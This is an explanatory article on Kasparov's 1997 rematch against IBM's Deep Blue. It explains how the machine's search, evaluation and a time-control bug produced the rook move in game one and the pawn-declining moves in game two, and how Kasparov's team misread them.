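# Kasparov's misreading of Deep Blue's moves in the 1997 chess rematch

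## The 1997 match and how Deep Blue chose its moves

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a six-game match in New York to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Two of the machine's choices misled Kasparov and his helpers. In game one, which Kasparov won, a bug made Deep Blue play a losing rook move, and Kasparov's side took it as a sign of very deep calculation. In game two, which Kasparov lost, Deep Blue left alone some pawns that its queen could have gone after, and Kasparov took this as a sign of human help. Both readings relied on assumptions about what chess programs could and could not do, which were partly right in 1997.

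### The two matches

Kasparov had already beaten machines from the same team twice. In 1989 he easily won two fast games against Deep Thought, an ancestor of Deep Blue. In February 1996 he played the first version of Deep Blue in Philadelphia, over six games at tournament speed. In their match report, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) recall that he lost the first game, the first time a computer had beaten a world champion under tournament conditions. He then won three games and drew two, which gave him the match 4–2, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

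The rematch ran from 3 to 11 May 1997 on the 35th floor of the Equitable Center in Manhattan. The prize fund was $1.1 million, of which $700,000 went to the winner. Each side had two hours for its first 40 moves. A member of IBM's team sat across the board from Kasparov, typed in his moves and played Deep Blue's replies, while the machine stood in a locked room down the hall (Hoekenga, *Mind over Machine*, 2007). Kasparov could see which move the machine played and how long it took, but not the calculation behind it.

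| Game | Date | White | Result | Moves | Score, Kasparov–Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 May | Kasparov | Kasparov won | 45 | 1–0 |
| 2 | 4 May | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 45 | 1–1 |
| 3 | 6 May | Kasparov | Draw | 48 | 1½–1½ |
| 4 | 7 May | Deep Blue | Draw | 56 | 2–2 |
| 5 | 10 May | Kasparov | Draw | 49 | 2½–2½ |
| 6 | 11 May | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 19 | 2½–3½ |

Deep Blue had Black in game one and White in game two, which helps in keeping the two episodes apart.

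### Reading the moves

Chess notation names each square by a letter for its file (column, a to h from White's left) and a number for its rank (row, 1 to 8 from White's side). A capital letter stands for the piece that moves: K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop, N for knight. Pawn moves have no capital letter. An x marks a capture, and a plus sign marks a check. The move number is followed by one dot for a move by White and three dots for a move by Black.

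The rook move of game one, 44...Rd1, is Black's 44th move, a rook going to d1. In game two, Deep Blue could have played Qb6 at move 36 and again at move 37, sending its queen after Black's pawns. It declined the pawns both times, playing 36.axb5 (the pawn on the a-file captures on b5) and then 37.Be4 (bishop to e4).

Three chess terms are needed to follow the match. Counterplay means active threats by the side with the worse position. A perpetual check is an endless series of checks that the other side cannot escape, which makes the game a draw. In a closed position, pawns block the lines along which rooks, bishops and queens move, so players rely more on slow manoeuvres than on quick captures.

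### From a position to a move

A chess program like Deep Blue has two parts, a search and an evaluation. The search plays out possible sequences of moves from the position on the board. The evaluation gives a position a number, usually in hundredths of a pawn, showing which side stands better. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this pairing to a 1952 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing, and Deep Blue still used it 45 years later.

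The crudest evaluation counts only material. In *Neural Networks for Chess*, Klein (2022) uses 100 for a pawn, 310 for a knight, 320 for a bishop, 500 for a rook and 900 for a queen, then adds or subtracts a little for where each piece stands. A knight on e4, in the middle of the board, gets 330. The program subtracts Black's total from White's, so a positive number means White is ahead.

Such a count misses every threat on the board, and the search has to make up for that. The program generates each legal move, then each legal reply, then each answer to those replies, forming a branching structure called a tree. One move by one side is a ply, so a search of ten plies looks five moves ahead for each player. The program evaluates the positions at the tips of the branches, then works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest of the scores directly below it if White is to move and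 the lowest if Black is. This procedure, called minimax, assumes that both sides will choose the move that suits them best.

Suppose material is level and the program, playing White, is comparing two moves. Its queen can take a pawn, or a rook can move to a better file, an improvement the evaluation scores at 20. But the queen is guarding a bishop, and if the queen takes the pawn, Black can take the bishop without losing anything in return.

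| White's move | Value at one ply | Black's best reply | Value at two plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | +100 | Takes the bishop | 100 − 320 = −220 |
| Rook to a better file | +20 | Improves a piece by 10 | 20 − 10 = +10 |

The program takes the pawn if it searches one ply, but moves the rook if it searches two. A third ply might reverse the ranking again if White's queen then had something valuable to capture. The value a program gives a move depends on how deep it searches, so when it leaves a pawn alone, the only reason may be that it searched slightly deeper.

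A chess position offers about 35 moves on average, by an estimate that Klein cites, so looking six plies ahead leads to nearly two billion positions. Alpha-beta search, which almost all programs of the period used, skips much of this tree without changing the result. In the example, suppose the program has already found that the rook move is worth +10. Once it finds the reply that takes the bishop, it can stop examining the queen's capture, because Black's other replies can only leave that capture at −220 or make it worse for White. On one simple position, Klein's alpha-beta program visited 9,050 positions in a three-ply search, compared with 46,828 for plain minimax.

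Nobody can predict how deep a search will get in three minutes, so programs search to a shallow depth first, then start again one ply deeper, and repeat for as long as they have time. Each round is called an iteration. Throughout the search, the program keeps the best line it has found so far, the principal variation, which consists of its preferred move, the best reply, and so on. When time runs out, the program plays the first move of that line.

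Each iteration starts from the previous iteration's best move and that move's value. If the deeper search shows that the move is worth less than this value, the move fails low, as the queen's capture does at the second ply in the example. The program must then find out how much less the move is worth and whether another move is now better, which can take far longer than an ordinary iteration.

Deep Blue had explicit rules for such cases. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, the designers' own technical account, describe a normal time target for each move, roughly the time left divided by the moves left before the next time limit. At 40 moves in two hours that is three minutes at most, and in practice less, because the team kept a reserve for breakdowns. The machine could run past the target if

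- the preferred move had dropped by 15 points or more since the last iteration,
- the preferred move looked likely to fail low, or
- a new move looked likely to come out better than expected.

The time limit for extending a search, called the "panic time", was about a third of all the time remaining. The conditions for an extension were met frequently during a game, but only one search in the 1997 match reached the limit. A long pause by Deep Blue was thus usually an automatic response to a change in its evaluation. Deep Blue also logged the moves it considered, their evaluations and the time spent, but Kasparov did not get to see the log during play.

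A chess program's search always stops at some depth, called the search horizon, and the program can't examine a line of play beyond it. Programmers have ways to reduce this problem. One is to keep following captures past the nominal depth until the position is quiet. Otherwise, a search that ended with a queen taking a guarded knight would count the knight as won, even though the queen would be captured on the next ply. Another is to extend the search along forcing lines, where each side has only one or two sensible moves. Neither helps much with a slow plan that brings an advantage only after twenty quiet moves. For that, a program depends on its evaluation to give credit early for features that tend to bring an advantage later, such as a file that may open or a king with thin cover.

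### The 1997 machine

Deep Blue ran on an IBM RS/6000 SP computer with 30 processors. Each processor controlled 16 special-purpose chess chips, 480 in all. One processor, the master, searched the top of the tree and passed positions to the other 29, which searched a few plies further and passed the resulting positions to the chips. In the middle of a game, a chip typically searched four or five more plies, plus captures. Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The 1996 machine had 216 slower chips.

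Published figures for the 1997 machine differ. IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page of company history, gives 32 processors and 200 million positions a second, while Schaeffer and Plaat, writing just after the match, give 32 nodes and 512 chips. The most reliable figures come from the machine's designers. Campbell and colleagues measured an average of 126 million positions a second over the match, for searches longer than a minute. The speed was about 100 million in tactical positions and close to 200 million in quiet ones, so IBM's figure reflects the machine's speed in quiet positions. Before the match, the chess columnist Raymond Keene had credited the machine with 1,000 million, which is about what 480 chips could do if none of them had to wait.

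At the measured average speed, Deep Blue searched some 23 billion positions in three minutes. Without any pruning, that would not be enough to finish the seventh ply of a tree with 35 moves at each turn. Deep Blue averaged 12.2 plies in three minutes, counting only the depth to which it examined every line. It searched forcing lines much further. The designers later ran a one-processor version, Deep Blue Junior, on the position before White's 37th move in game two. They estimated that the twelfth iteration reached between 29 and 39 plies at its deepest. Deep Blue could therefore see about six moves ahead for each side everywhere, and perhaps fifteen to twenty in a few narrow lines. An opponent who saw only the moves could not tell how deeply it had searched to choose any of them.

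Timing differences among Deep Blue's many processors also meant that it could search the same position differently on a second run. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that this made the system harder to debug.

After 1996, the team judged the search acceptable and spent the great majority of its time on the evaluation rather than on speed. It redesigned the evaluation completely, increasing the number of features from around 6,400 to over 8,000. A feature is a pattern that the chip can recognise, from a particular piece on a particular square to a complicated arrangement of pawns around a king. Each feature has a value, and the evaluation is essentially the sum of these values. Because the chip computed this sum in hardware, a richer evaluation did not slow the search the way it would have in an ordinary program. However, once the chip was made, the team could change the values of its features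 but could not add new ones.

Many of the new features addressed faults seen in the 1996 games or in test games against the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Benjamin had beaten Deep Blue Junior 2–0 before the first match, which did much to convince the team that he would make a good adviser. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, he worked on the program full-time from August 1996. He also put together most of the opening book, the store of prepared first moves, with help from three other grandmasters.

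Deep Blue's evaluation of a position went beyond counting pawns. For example, it scored a rook on a file by which pawns stood in the rook's way, how well the enemy guarded the far end, and how close the file was to the centre, with an addition to king safety if the rook bore on the enemy king. If a pawn blocked the file but might soon leave it by capturing something, the rook got about half the value of an open file. Campbell and colleagues write that this rule was critically important in game two. A human player would describe the same preference as preparing to open a file later, but Deep Blue got it from a number in a table.

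### What Kasparov expected

Very little of this was public in May 1997. Kasparov based his idea of computers on playing them, and he had mostly won. In 1985 he beat 32 computer opponents simultaneously. In 1994 he lost a blitz game, with five minutes for each side, to the commercial program Fritz 3 (The Forward, *20 Years Ago, Deep Blue Beat Garry Kasparov*). But blitz rewards quick calculation, so he could reasonably treat it as separate from slow chess. His most recent evidence from slow chess was the 1996 match, in which he had improved as it went on.

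The last game of the first match seemed to show how to beat Deep Blue. Kasparov kept the centre closed and pushed his pawns forward on both wings until Deep Blue's bishop and one of its rooks were stuck in a corner and it could do little except move its king back and forth. Keene (1997), in *Mind-bending*, reprinted the game two weeks before the rematch and drew the usual lesson, that computers were superb at calculating tactics but "deficient in long-range strategic planning".

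Kasparov's camp thought along the same lines. Khodarkovsky, a member of Kasparov's team, and Shamkovich write in *A new era* that the computer play they were used to was "materialistic and tactical" and showed no grasp of long-term weaknesses or of how pieces work together. This view had good technical grounds. Material is the largest and most certain item in a simple evaluation, and the harm from a positional drawback often appears only beyond the search horizon, so a program with crude positional scores will usually accept the drawback to win a pawn. The generalisation held for most programs Kasparov could have met, but it assumed a typical balance between search and evaluation, and IBM had just spent a year changing that balance in Deep Blue.

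Kasparov still built his match strategy on it. In an article for *Time* magazine soon after the match, which Schaeffer and Plaat quote, he described the conventional anti-computer approach he had followed, which was to avoid early confrontation, play slowly, outmanoeuvre the machine until it made positional mistakes, and then make no tactical mistakes himself. He said this worked perfectly in game one but not in any later game.

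Kasparov's reliance on the chess program Fritz probably made his misreading worse. Klein, drawing on Kasparov's later book about the match, reports that Kasparov used Fritz to train and to judge what computers could do. Fritz was known as "somewhat of a 'pawn snatcher'", sharp in tactics and weaker in positional judgement than some of its rivals. Anyone who judged computer chess by Fritz would expect a machine to grab pawns and would find it strange when one did not. Fritz had also beaten IBM's entry at the 1995 computer world championship in Hong Kong, which seemed to justify using it as a standard. Klein calls that entry Deep Blue, but by the designers' chronology it must have been the prototype, Deep Thought 2, because the full machine played its only tournament-speed games before 1997 in its earlier match against Kasparov. Klein admits to speculating about how much the reliance on Fritz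 mattered. Schaeffer and Plaat are less cautious, and say that Kasparov refused to believe Deep Blue could be much better than commercial programs.

Kasparov had no games by the full 1997 machine to study before the rematch, although Deep Blue Junior had toured and played exhibition games. IBM, by contrast, had all of his published games. Schaeffer and Plaat describe extensive secret preparation by IBM after the Philadelphia match, and say outsiders knew only that the new machine had a redesigned chip and that Benjamin was working on its chess knowledge. When Kasparov called for a third match after the rematch, he asked to see the logs of ten Deep Blue games in advance.

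In April 1997, a Reuters story in the Los Angeles Times, *Deep Blue Scientists Try Human Touch to Checkmate Kasparov*, quoted an IBM scientist promising "a lot of human input" for the rematch. Few people outside the company seem to have changed their forecasts much. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four of the six points. Keene predicted 4–2, as did Lake (1997), writing from the University of Alberta, where computer chess was a serious research subject. Kasparov had just won convincingly against the world's leading grandmasters at Linares in Spain, and his rating was a record 2820. After game one, some people were talking of a rout by Kasparov.

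### Changes to the program between games

The rules did not guarantee that Kasparov would face the same program in every game. Gherrity (1997), in *DB Tweaking Between Games*, a message to an internet discussion group two days after the match, quotes rule 13 as IBM had published it. IBM could replace any or all of the hardware and software "at any time during play", provided that work in the playing hall was absolutely necessary and that nobody did it while Kasparov was to move. Gherrity found no rule about changes between games and concluded that they were not forbidden. An archived encyclopedia article, *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, states that the rules provided for such changes, and that the developers said they had used them to repair weaknesses the games had exposed. IBM's published *Rules* for the 1996 match already contained a nearly identical clause on replacing software during play.

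Deep Blue's design allowed its team to change the values of the features, the part of the search that ran as ordinary software, and the opening book overnight. For the opening book, the team kept a small file of last-minute corrections. Nobody could give the chips new patterns to recognise in a day, but new values alone can change which of two close moves scores higher. Kasparov's side knew that such changes were possible but didn't know what they were. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich inferred from the contrast in play that IBM had adjusted the scoring between games one and two, and wrote that from then on Kasparov's team could never be sure which Deep Blue it would meet.

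## Game one: the rook move caused by a bug

By the 43rd move of game one, on 3 May 1997, Kasparov had a winning endgame with White. Between moves 29 and 31 he had deliberately given up a rook for a bishop and a pawn because, according to Schaeffer and Plaat, he believed that computers could not judge uneven trades properly. This left him with two connected passed pawns far up the board, which decided the game. Connected passed pawns are pawns on neighbouring files that no opposing pawn can block or capture.

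Deep Blue helped Kasparov by misjudging the endgame. Its move 33...Qb5 offered to exchange queens. In *Komodo 8*, the chess writer Albert Silver (2014) compared Deep Blue's log for this move with grandmaster John Nunn's notes and the evaluation of Komodo 8, a much stronger program from 2014. In the log, Deep Blue scored the move at −6, less than a tenth of a pawn from equality. Nunn called it a serious error, because without queens White's advanced pawns counted for more than Black's small material advantage. Komodo put White 0.69 of a pawn ahead after it, and found that 33...Rd7 would have kept the game level.

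Albert Silver writes that Deep Blue could not recover from this mistake. Schaeffer and Plaat, however, report that analysis after the game found Deep Blue could still have drawn even after the queens were traded. If they are right, Deep Blue made another mistake in the next few moves. By move 43 the outcome was in little doubt. Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team recalled in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, a radio story by Stephanie Foo, that any chess expert in the audience could see the machine would eventually lose.

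### The last three moves

A run of exchanges on g4 removed several more pieces. After 43.Rxg4, going by the game score in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, these pieces remained:

| | White (Kasparov) | Black (Deep Blue) |
|---|---|---|
| King | f2 | h6 |
| Rooks | g4 | d8, e8 |
| Bishop | c3 | none |
| Pawns | a3, b4, c2, f5, g6 | a4, b5, c6, e4 |

By the piece values given earlier, Black is ahead in material, 1,400 to 1,320. But White's pawn on g6 is two steps from becoming a queen, and the one on f5 is three steps away. White's bishop covers f6 and g7, two of the squares they have to cross, and the rook supports the g-pawn from behind. Black's own passed pawn, on e4, has three steps to go, and White's king is close enough to stop it.

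Deep Blue played 43...Rd5, attacking Kasparov's pawn on f5. He pushed it to f6, where his bishop guarded it. His two pawns now stood side by side on the sixth rank, and he was ready to push one of them again.

Deep Blue had been going to play 44...Rf5. This checks White's king along the f-file, so White has to respond before he can push a pawn. The rook also attacks the pawn on f6. After 45.Ke3, for example, Black can play 45...Rxf6 46.Bxf6. Black gives up a rook for a pawn and ends up a bishop down, which should lose, but this breaks up the pair of pawns, and White still needs some effort to win.

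Deep Blue played 44...Rd1 instead, moving the rook to the far end of the board. The move gives no check, attacks nothing, and leaves both white pawns free to advance. Kasparov replied 45.g7, threatening 46.f7, which would attack the rook on e8, the only piece guarding the g-pawn's promotion square. If Black brings the other rook back with 45...Rd7 to cover f7, White can promote at once. Black has to take the new queen, and White's rook recaptures (46.g8=Q Rxg8 47.Rxg8). The Deep Blue team resigned after 45.g7.

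In these two sample lines Black ends up with the same material, a rook and four pawns against a rook, a bishop and four pawns. So the rook move probably did Deep Blue no harm except to shorten the game. It was still a strange choice, because 44...Rd1 did nothing, while 44...Rf5 would at least have made White respond.

### The bug

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, explained the move in his 2002 book *Behind Deep Blue*. He writes that Deep Blue was going to play 44...Rf5 to prolong the game, but a bug made it play "the instantly losing move 44. ... Rd1". A poster copied out the passages while arguing with the chess programmer Robert Hyatt in an internet forum thread, *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*

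The team had seen this bug before. In a training match before the rematch, Deep Blue Junior played the American grandmaster Larry Christiansen. In the first game it built a promising position and then gave away a pawn "for no apparent chess reason". Hsu blames a software bug, related to how the program handled time control, that made it play a random move. After game one against Kasparov, Joe Hoane, who was responsible for much of the software, worked late and fixed the bug. Hsu says it had troubled the team for over a month.

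Campbell's account agrees with this on the main points. He told Foo that the machine had been calculating a move that would make the game last as long as possible, and that "at the last second, it switched to a completely different move". Foo's narration is careless in places (it calls the six-game match best of five), but these are Campbell's own recorded words.

Campbell had already told the story to the statistician Nate Silver, for the book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). A user of the chess database Chessgames.com copied the passage onto its page *Deep Blue (Computer)* in September 2012. In it, Campbell says that the team had seen the bug once before, in a test game earlier in 1997, and thought they had fixed it, but "there was one case that we had missed". He doesn't name the opponent in the test game, but it was presumably Christiansen. Hsu's remark about a month of trouble suggests,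 unlike Campbell's account, that the team knew the problem was unsolved. Silver also dates the repair to the next day rather than that night. Either way, the fault was gone before game two began on 4 May, so it cannot explain anything Deep Blue did in that game.

Neither man describes the faulty code, but a fault in time control would fit a last-moment switch of moves. A search could end at the normal time target, during an extension or at the panic time, and in each case the program had to return the best move found so far. A mistake in one of the rarer cases could easily survive testing and would do no harm until a search ended that way. This is more likely to happen in a losing position, because the evaluation of the preferred move keeps dropping and the rules for extra time apply more often. This mechanism is a guess, although Campbell's remark about a missed case supports it.

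It would also explain why the move was so bad. In *Oral History of Murray Campbell*, recorded in 2005, Campbell told the museum curator Dag Spicer (2006) that chess programs can contain horrendous errors and still play reasonable moves, because the search still looks for the best continuation using the program's other knowledge. If one feature in the evaluation has the wrong value, for instance, the program may misplace a piece but will still detect that a pawn is about to become a queen. The search can't correct a fault that occurs after it has finished. In this game, the search had found 44...Rf5, and the program then played a different move.

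### What "random move" means here

Hsu and Campbell both call the result a random move, but later writers have understood the phrase in different ways. Nate Silver writes that the program was "unable to select a move" and fell back on a last-resort fail-safe, which picked a move completely at random. In his version, someone on the team had deliberately programmed the random choice for emergencies. A press report in Chess Daily News also says the machine picked a move at random. An article in Creative Loafing Tampa about a short film on the match is closer to Hsu's version and says Deep Blue made a random move when it ran up against a time limit.

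The fail-safe is the least supported part of Nate Silver's account. Silver describes it in his own words rather than quoting Campbell, and it fits badly with what Campbell told Foo, which was that the machine had selected a move and was about to play it. It also fits badly with the Christiansen game, where Deep Blue Junior had a good position and should have had no trouble finding a move.

Hyatt objected, asking who would program a chess engine to choose a random move. Another poster answered that a bug could have made the choice essentially random without anyone intending it.

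The second reading is safer. The move was random in the sense that it was unrelated to the search's evaluations, but the program may not have picked it by chance from the legal moves. It might have played the first move in an internal list, or one left over from an earlier stage of the calculation, and an observer could not have told the difference. The two accounts may be compatible if the bug lost the chosen move and a safeguard then supplied a legal one to keep the program from hanging, though neither Hsu nor Campbell says this happened.

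The position is consistent with an arbitrary choice. Black had 25 legal moves after 44.f6, and 22 of them were rook moves. A program that ignored the value of moves would most likely have moved a rook, and few of the rook moves made sense.

Deep Blue's parallel search also made its choices vary from one run to the next, as Hsu acknowledged after the 1996 match in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. This variation cannot account for the rook move. It can change which of two similarly scored moves Deep Blue plays, but the search has still examined both and rated them highly. Hsu and Campbell describe a move that replaced the result of the search.

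The Chess Daily News report also confuses the two games. It places the puzzling move "either at the end of the first game or the beginning of the second", calls it a sacrifice, and says a bug caused it. It illustrates the move with a comment by the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan about defending while ahead to prevent any counterplay. That comment can't be about 44...Rd1, since Deep Blue was losing by then and the move defended nothing. It describes Deep Blue's play in game two, which this bug did not cause.

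### What Kasparov's team made of it

Kasparov and his team did not know about the bug. According to Klein, who cites Hsu's book, 44...Rd1 perplexed Kasparov, and he and his team analysed at length why Deep Blue had played it instead of 44...Rf5, the natural defence. They concluded that Deep Blue must have calculated that 44...Rf5 would lose to a forced mate in 20 moves or more.

The evidence for this story is second-hand. Klein introduces it with the word "allegedly", and Campbell told Foo only that he had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to find the logic in the move. Neither Hsu nor Campbell was with the team that evening. The story must have come from someone who was there. Schaeffer and Plaat name the grandmaster Yuri Dokhoian and Frederic Friedel as members of the team, but neither Klein nor Campbell identifies the source.

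It is harder still to say how much of the theory was Kasparov's own. Klein gives the conclusion to Kasparov and his team together, while Campbell speaks of the team's analysis. Nate Silver assigns the belief to Kasparov alone, writing that he took the move for a sign of superior intelligence and never considered a bug. None of the three quotes Kasparov saying anything of the kind. It seems likely that the team discussed the move at length and took the idea of a very deep calculation seriously. It is less certain that Kasparov was convinced by it, and the figure of 20 moves could easily be a rough one that someone gave in conversation. (Nate Silver's further claim, that the move unsettled Kasparov for the rest of the match, is a separate matter, and Kasparov has denied it through an aide.)

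In their careful account from the time, Schaeffer and Plaat mention some time-wasting moves by Deep Blue and one poor positional move, but not 44...Rd1. They describe an exuberant Kasparov coming down to the auditorium afterwards to take questions. Most people watching thought a lost position had simply ended a little early.

Kasparov's team had some reason to consider a malfunction. Campbell told Spicer that programming errors had crashed Deep Blue during the 1996 match, and that the team had to restart it a couple of times and explain to Kasparov what was happening. Unlike a crash, however, a legal move played in the normal way gives observers no obvious sign of a malfunction. Campbell also said that while preparing the machine, his team had often assumed that a strange move was a bug, investigated, and found that every other move was worse. He said a strange move from a well-tested program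 was "almost always a good move rather than a bug".

Hyatt made much the same mistake as Kasparov's team, some 15 years later and with far more information. He had written strong chess programs and proofread the manuscript of Hsu's book, but he had forgotten the passage about the bug and called the story nonsense in the forum. According to the poster he was arguing with, he suggested that 44...Rd1 might have been the best move Deep Blue could find, which would have implied an extremely deep search. He accepted that there had been a bug after seeing the quotation and checking the book.

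### Could a deep search have chosen 44...Rd1?

The theory of Kasparov's team fits the way chess programs choose moves. A program scores checkmate as worse than any loss of material, and if all its moves lead to mate, it normally picks the one that delays mate longest. So it might reject 44...Rf5 if it found a forced mate after that move but none after 44...Rd1, even though 44...Rd1 loses a rook. For the theory to be right, 44...Rf5 would have to allow a forced mate that the machine could calculate to the end, and 44...Rd1 would have to delay mate longer, or at least appear to.

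Nothing on the board suggests this. After 44...Rd1 White's pawns are further advanced and still connected, and it is White's turn to move. One would expect mate to come sooner there than after 44...Rf5, where White has had to spend a move on his king and has only one advanced pawn left. A mate in 20 after 44...Rf5 would be a reason to play that move, unless 44...Rd1 lasted even longer.

A mate in 20 would also have been far too deep for Deep Blue to find. Counted from White's reply to 44...Rf5, it takes 39 plies, and the rook move itself makes 40. Deep Blue's designers reported an average depth of 12.2 plies for a three-minute search. Hyatt gives a higher count elsewhere in the thread, where he reads a log entry such as 9(6) as 15 plies, nine in the main computer and six on the chips. Deep Blue's log for several three-minute searches in game one stops at 11(6), which would be 17 plies on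 his reading, still less than half the required depth.

Deep Blue did search some forcing lines much further, possibly as deep as 39 plies. But following a single line that far does not prove a forced mate, because the program has to show that White can win against every defence. After the first check, Black would have had plenty of quiet moves. Searches do go deeper in endgames, which usually have fewer possible moves, but Black had 25 legal moves in this one, not much simpler than an average position with about 35.

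Deep Blue also could not have looked up the answer in a database. Campbell told Spicer that its databases gave the exact result for positions with five or fewer pieces, and for some with six. After 44.f6, there were 15 pieces on the board, counting kings and pawns.

A program's limited search depth is also a common reason for strange moves in losing positions, and it requires no deep insight. If the program finds that it will soon lose a rook, it may play a check or a sacrifice that delays the loss until just beyond its search depth. But this effect would have favoured 44...Rf5, which gives check and holds up the pawns. The trouble after 44...Rd1 begins with White's next move, which even a shallow search would reach.

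Albert Silver's comparison with Komodo 8 covers three positions from game one, the last at move 33, so it doesn't include a modern engine's evaluation of move 44. It does show that Deep Blue had offered the queen exchange that led to this endgame eleven moves before the rook move. Kasparov's team could have considered that offer that evening without access to the log, since a machine that could see 20 moves ahead would have had good reason to avoid the exchange.

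## Game two: why Deep Blue declined the pawns

Deep Blue had White in game two, on 4 May, and Kasparov chose a passive line of the Ruy Lopez, an old and thoroughly studied opening. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, he wanted a closed position, in which Deep Blue was reputed to be much weaker. But Deep Blue handled the position well. It lined up both rooks on the a-file, behind its own pawn, then opened a second front on the other wing with 26.f4. In notes quoted by Albert Silver, Nunn calls this exceptional for a computer and says that none of the home programs he tested found the move at tournament speed.

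At move 35 a white bishop took a knight on d6, and Black's bishop took back. That left these pieces on the board, with White to play:

| | White (Deep Blue) | Black (Kasparov) |
|---|---|---|
| King | g1 | g8 |
| Queen | f2 | e8 |
| Rooks | a1, a2 | a8, c8 |
| Bishop | c2 | d6 |
| Pawns | a4, b4, c3, d5, f5, g2, h3 | a6, b5, c4, e5, f6, g7, h6 |

Material is level, but White stands clearly better. A column in The Independent attributed this to the passed pawn on d5. Black's bishop has to stay on d6 to stop it. White also decides when the a-file opens, because the a4 pawn can capture on b5 at any time, and both white rooks are already behind it.

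Black's bishop was stuck behind its own pawn on e5. If the pawn advanced to e4, the bishop would attack h2, the square beside White's king, and Black's queen could join the attack from e5. The pawn would also obstruct White's bishop. This advance, ...e4, was Black's main hope of counterplay, and it explains both of Deep Blue's choices.

### Move 36: two pawns on offer

The obvious move was 36.Qb6, which attacks the undefended bishop on d6 and the pawn on a6. Hartston (1997), in *Chess*, a newspaper column dated the day after the game, reports that grandmasters watching predicted 36.Qb6 Rd8 37.axb5 Rab8 38.Qxa6 e4. In this line Black defends the bishop with a rook but loses the pawns on b5 and a6, leaving White two pawns up.

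Playing 36.Qb6 would have won two pawns, but Black would have played ...e4 with White's queen on the far side of the board from its king. Nunn thought this gave Black considerable counterplay, based on ...Qe5 and perhaps a further push to e3. He therefore called 36.Qb6 wrong in his notes, as given in *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015).

A program that searched only five plies ahead would find the two extra pawns and no drawback. Black's push to e4 comes on the sixth ply, and ...Qe5 can follow on the eighth. In one line that the chess program Toga later produced, Black's queen reaches h2 with check on the twelfth.

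Deep Blue played 36.axb5 instead. After 36...axb5 each side had lost one pawn, and the a-file was open. Deep Blue's evaluation probably scored this position higher because White's rooks could now receive the full value for an open file, rather than half the value for one that might soon open.

### Move 37: one pawn at most

Deep Blue could now play Qb6 again, attacking the same bishop and the pawn on b5. This time there was less to win, because Black had only one weak pawn left on that side and the queen on e8 guarded it.

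Deep Blue played 37.Be4. The bishop stands directly in front of Black's e-pawn, so the pawn can't advance. Black has no pawn that could drive the bishop away, and Black's dark-squared bishop can never attack it. The bishop also supports the pawn on d5.

After this, Kasparov could do little but wait. Nunn writes that Black could not both keep the bishop on d6 and defend the pawn on b5, while White had plenty of time to bring the queen and rook in along the a-file. The game went that way, with 37...Rxa2 38.Qxa2 Qd7 39.Qa7 Rc7 40.Qb6. Deep Blue played Qb6 three moves after declining it, when Black could no longer answer with ...e4.

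Strong players learn to stop an opponent's only active plan before they take material, because a weak pawn will often still be weak a few moves later. A player who does this seems to have thought about what the opponent wants. In 2001 Seirawan told *Wired* that Deep Blue had played "an incredibly refined move" by defending while ahead. Silver quotes him in an article that treats 36.axb5 as the disputed move, but the description fits 37.Be4 better. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich write that 37.Be4 surprised many observers, since Qb6 went after material and so seemed more typical of a computer. Kasparov claimed after game three that only the top players in the world could find 37.Be4.

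But not all human experts preferred Deep Blue's moves. The grandmasters in Hartston's report predicted the line that wins two pawns, although they may have been guessing what a computer would do. Another column in The Independent said that going after the pawns with Qb6 would have given White a big advantage at either move.

### The log for move 37

Hyatt quoted Deep Blue's log for this move in the same forum thread where he argued about the bug. The values are in hundredths of a pawn.

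| Depth in plies | Preferred move | Value | Time counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Qb6 | 53 | 9 |
| 10 | Qb6 | 55 | 33 |
| 11 | Qb6, then Be4 | 32, then 37 | 182 |
| 12 (unfinished) | Be4 | 37 | 199 |

After nine plies Deep Blue rated Qb6 best, at 53, or about half a pawn. The principal variation in the log, in ordinary notation, was 37.Qb6 Rxa2 38.Rxa2 Bc7 39.Qe6+ Kh8 40.Be4 Ra8 41.Kh2 Rb8 42.g3 Qf8. The players exchange a pair of rooks but capture no pawns. White's bishop also goes to e4 in this line, three moves later than in the game.

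At ten plies Deep Blue still ranked Qb6 first, with a value of 55. The expected line it printed again contained no pawn capture, so the 55 was credit for a better position.

At eleven plies, the score for Qb6 fell to 32. The search had found a better defence for Black, but the log doesn't show it because it prints an expected line only for the move ranked highest. Later analysis by other programs suggests 38...Ra8, which contests the a-file instead of moving the bishop to safety. The bishop on d6 is then undefended, but if White's queen takes it, Black's rook takes the rook on a2.

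This is a fail low, and the 23-point drop was large enough for Deep Blue to exceed its normal time target. The tenth iteration had added 24 to the time counter, and the eleventh added 149. During the eleventh, the program went through White's 36 other legal moves and found that Be4 was worth 37, five points more than Qb6, so Be4 became the preferred move.

The twelfth iteration had only just started when time ran out. Be4 was still at 37, and Deep Blue played it.

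A margin of five hundredths of a pawn is very small, and Deep Blue's search varied from one run to the next, so the machine might well have played 37.Qb6 on another day. Anyone who took 37.Be4 as a sign of a settled plan would probably have been surprised by how close the decision was.

Hyatt draws a stronger conclusion from the log. He says that Kasparov was simply wrong about the tactics, that Qb6 does not win a pawn, and that there was nothing positional about Deep Blue's choice. His first two points fit the log well, but the last goes too far. The search explains why Qb6 lost value but not, by itself, why Be4 was worth 37, because Deep Blue's main line at twelve plies contains no pawn capture either. That value came from the positional part of the evaluation.

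### Three minutes or fifteen?

Schaeffer and Plaat write that Deep Blue spent roughly 15 minutes on 37.Be4, which would make it a very unusual decision. The time counter in the log is at 199 when the search stops.

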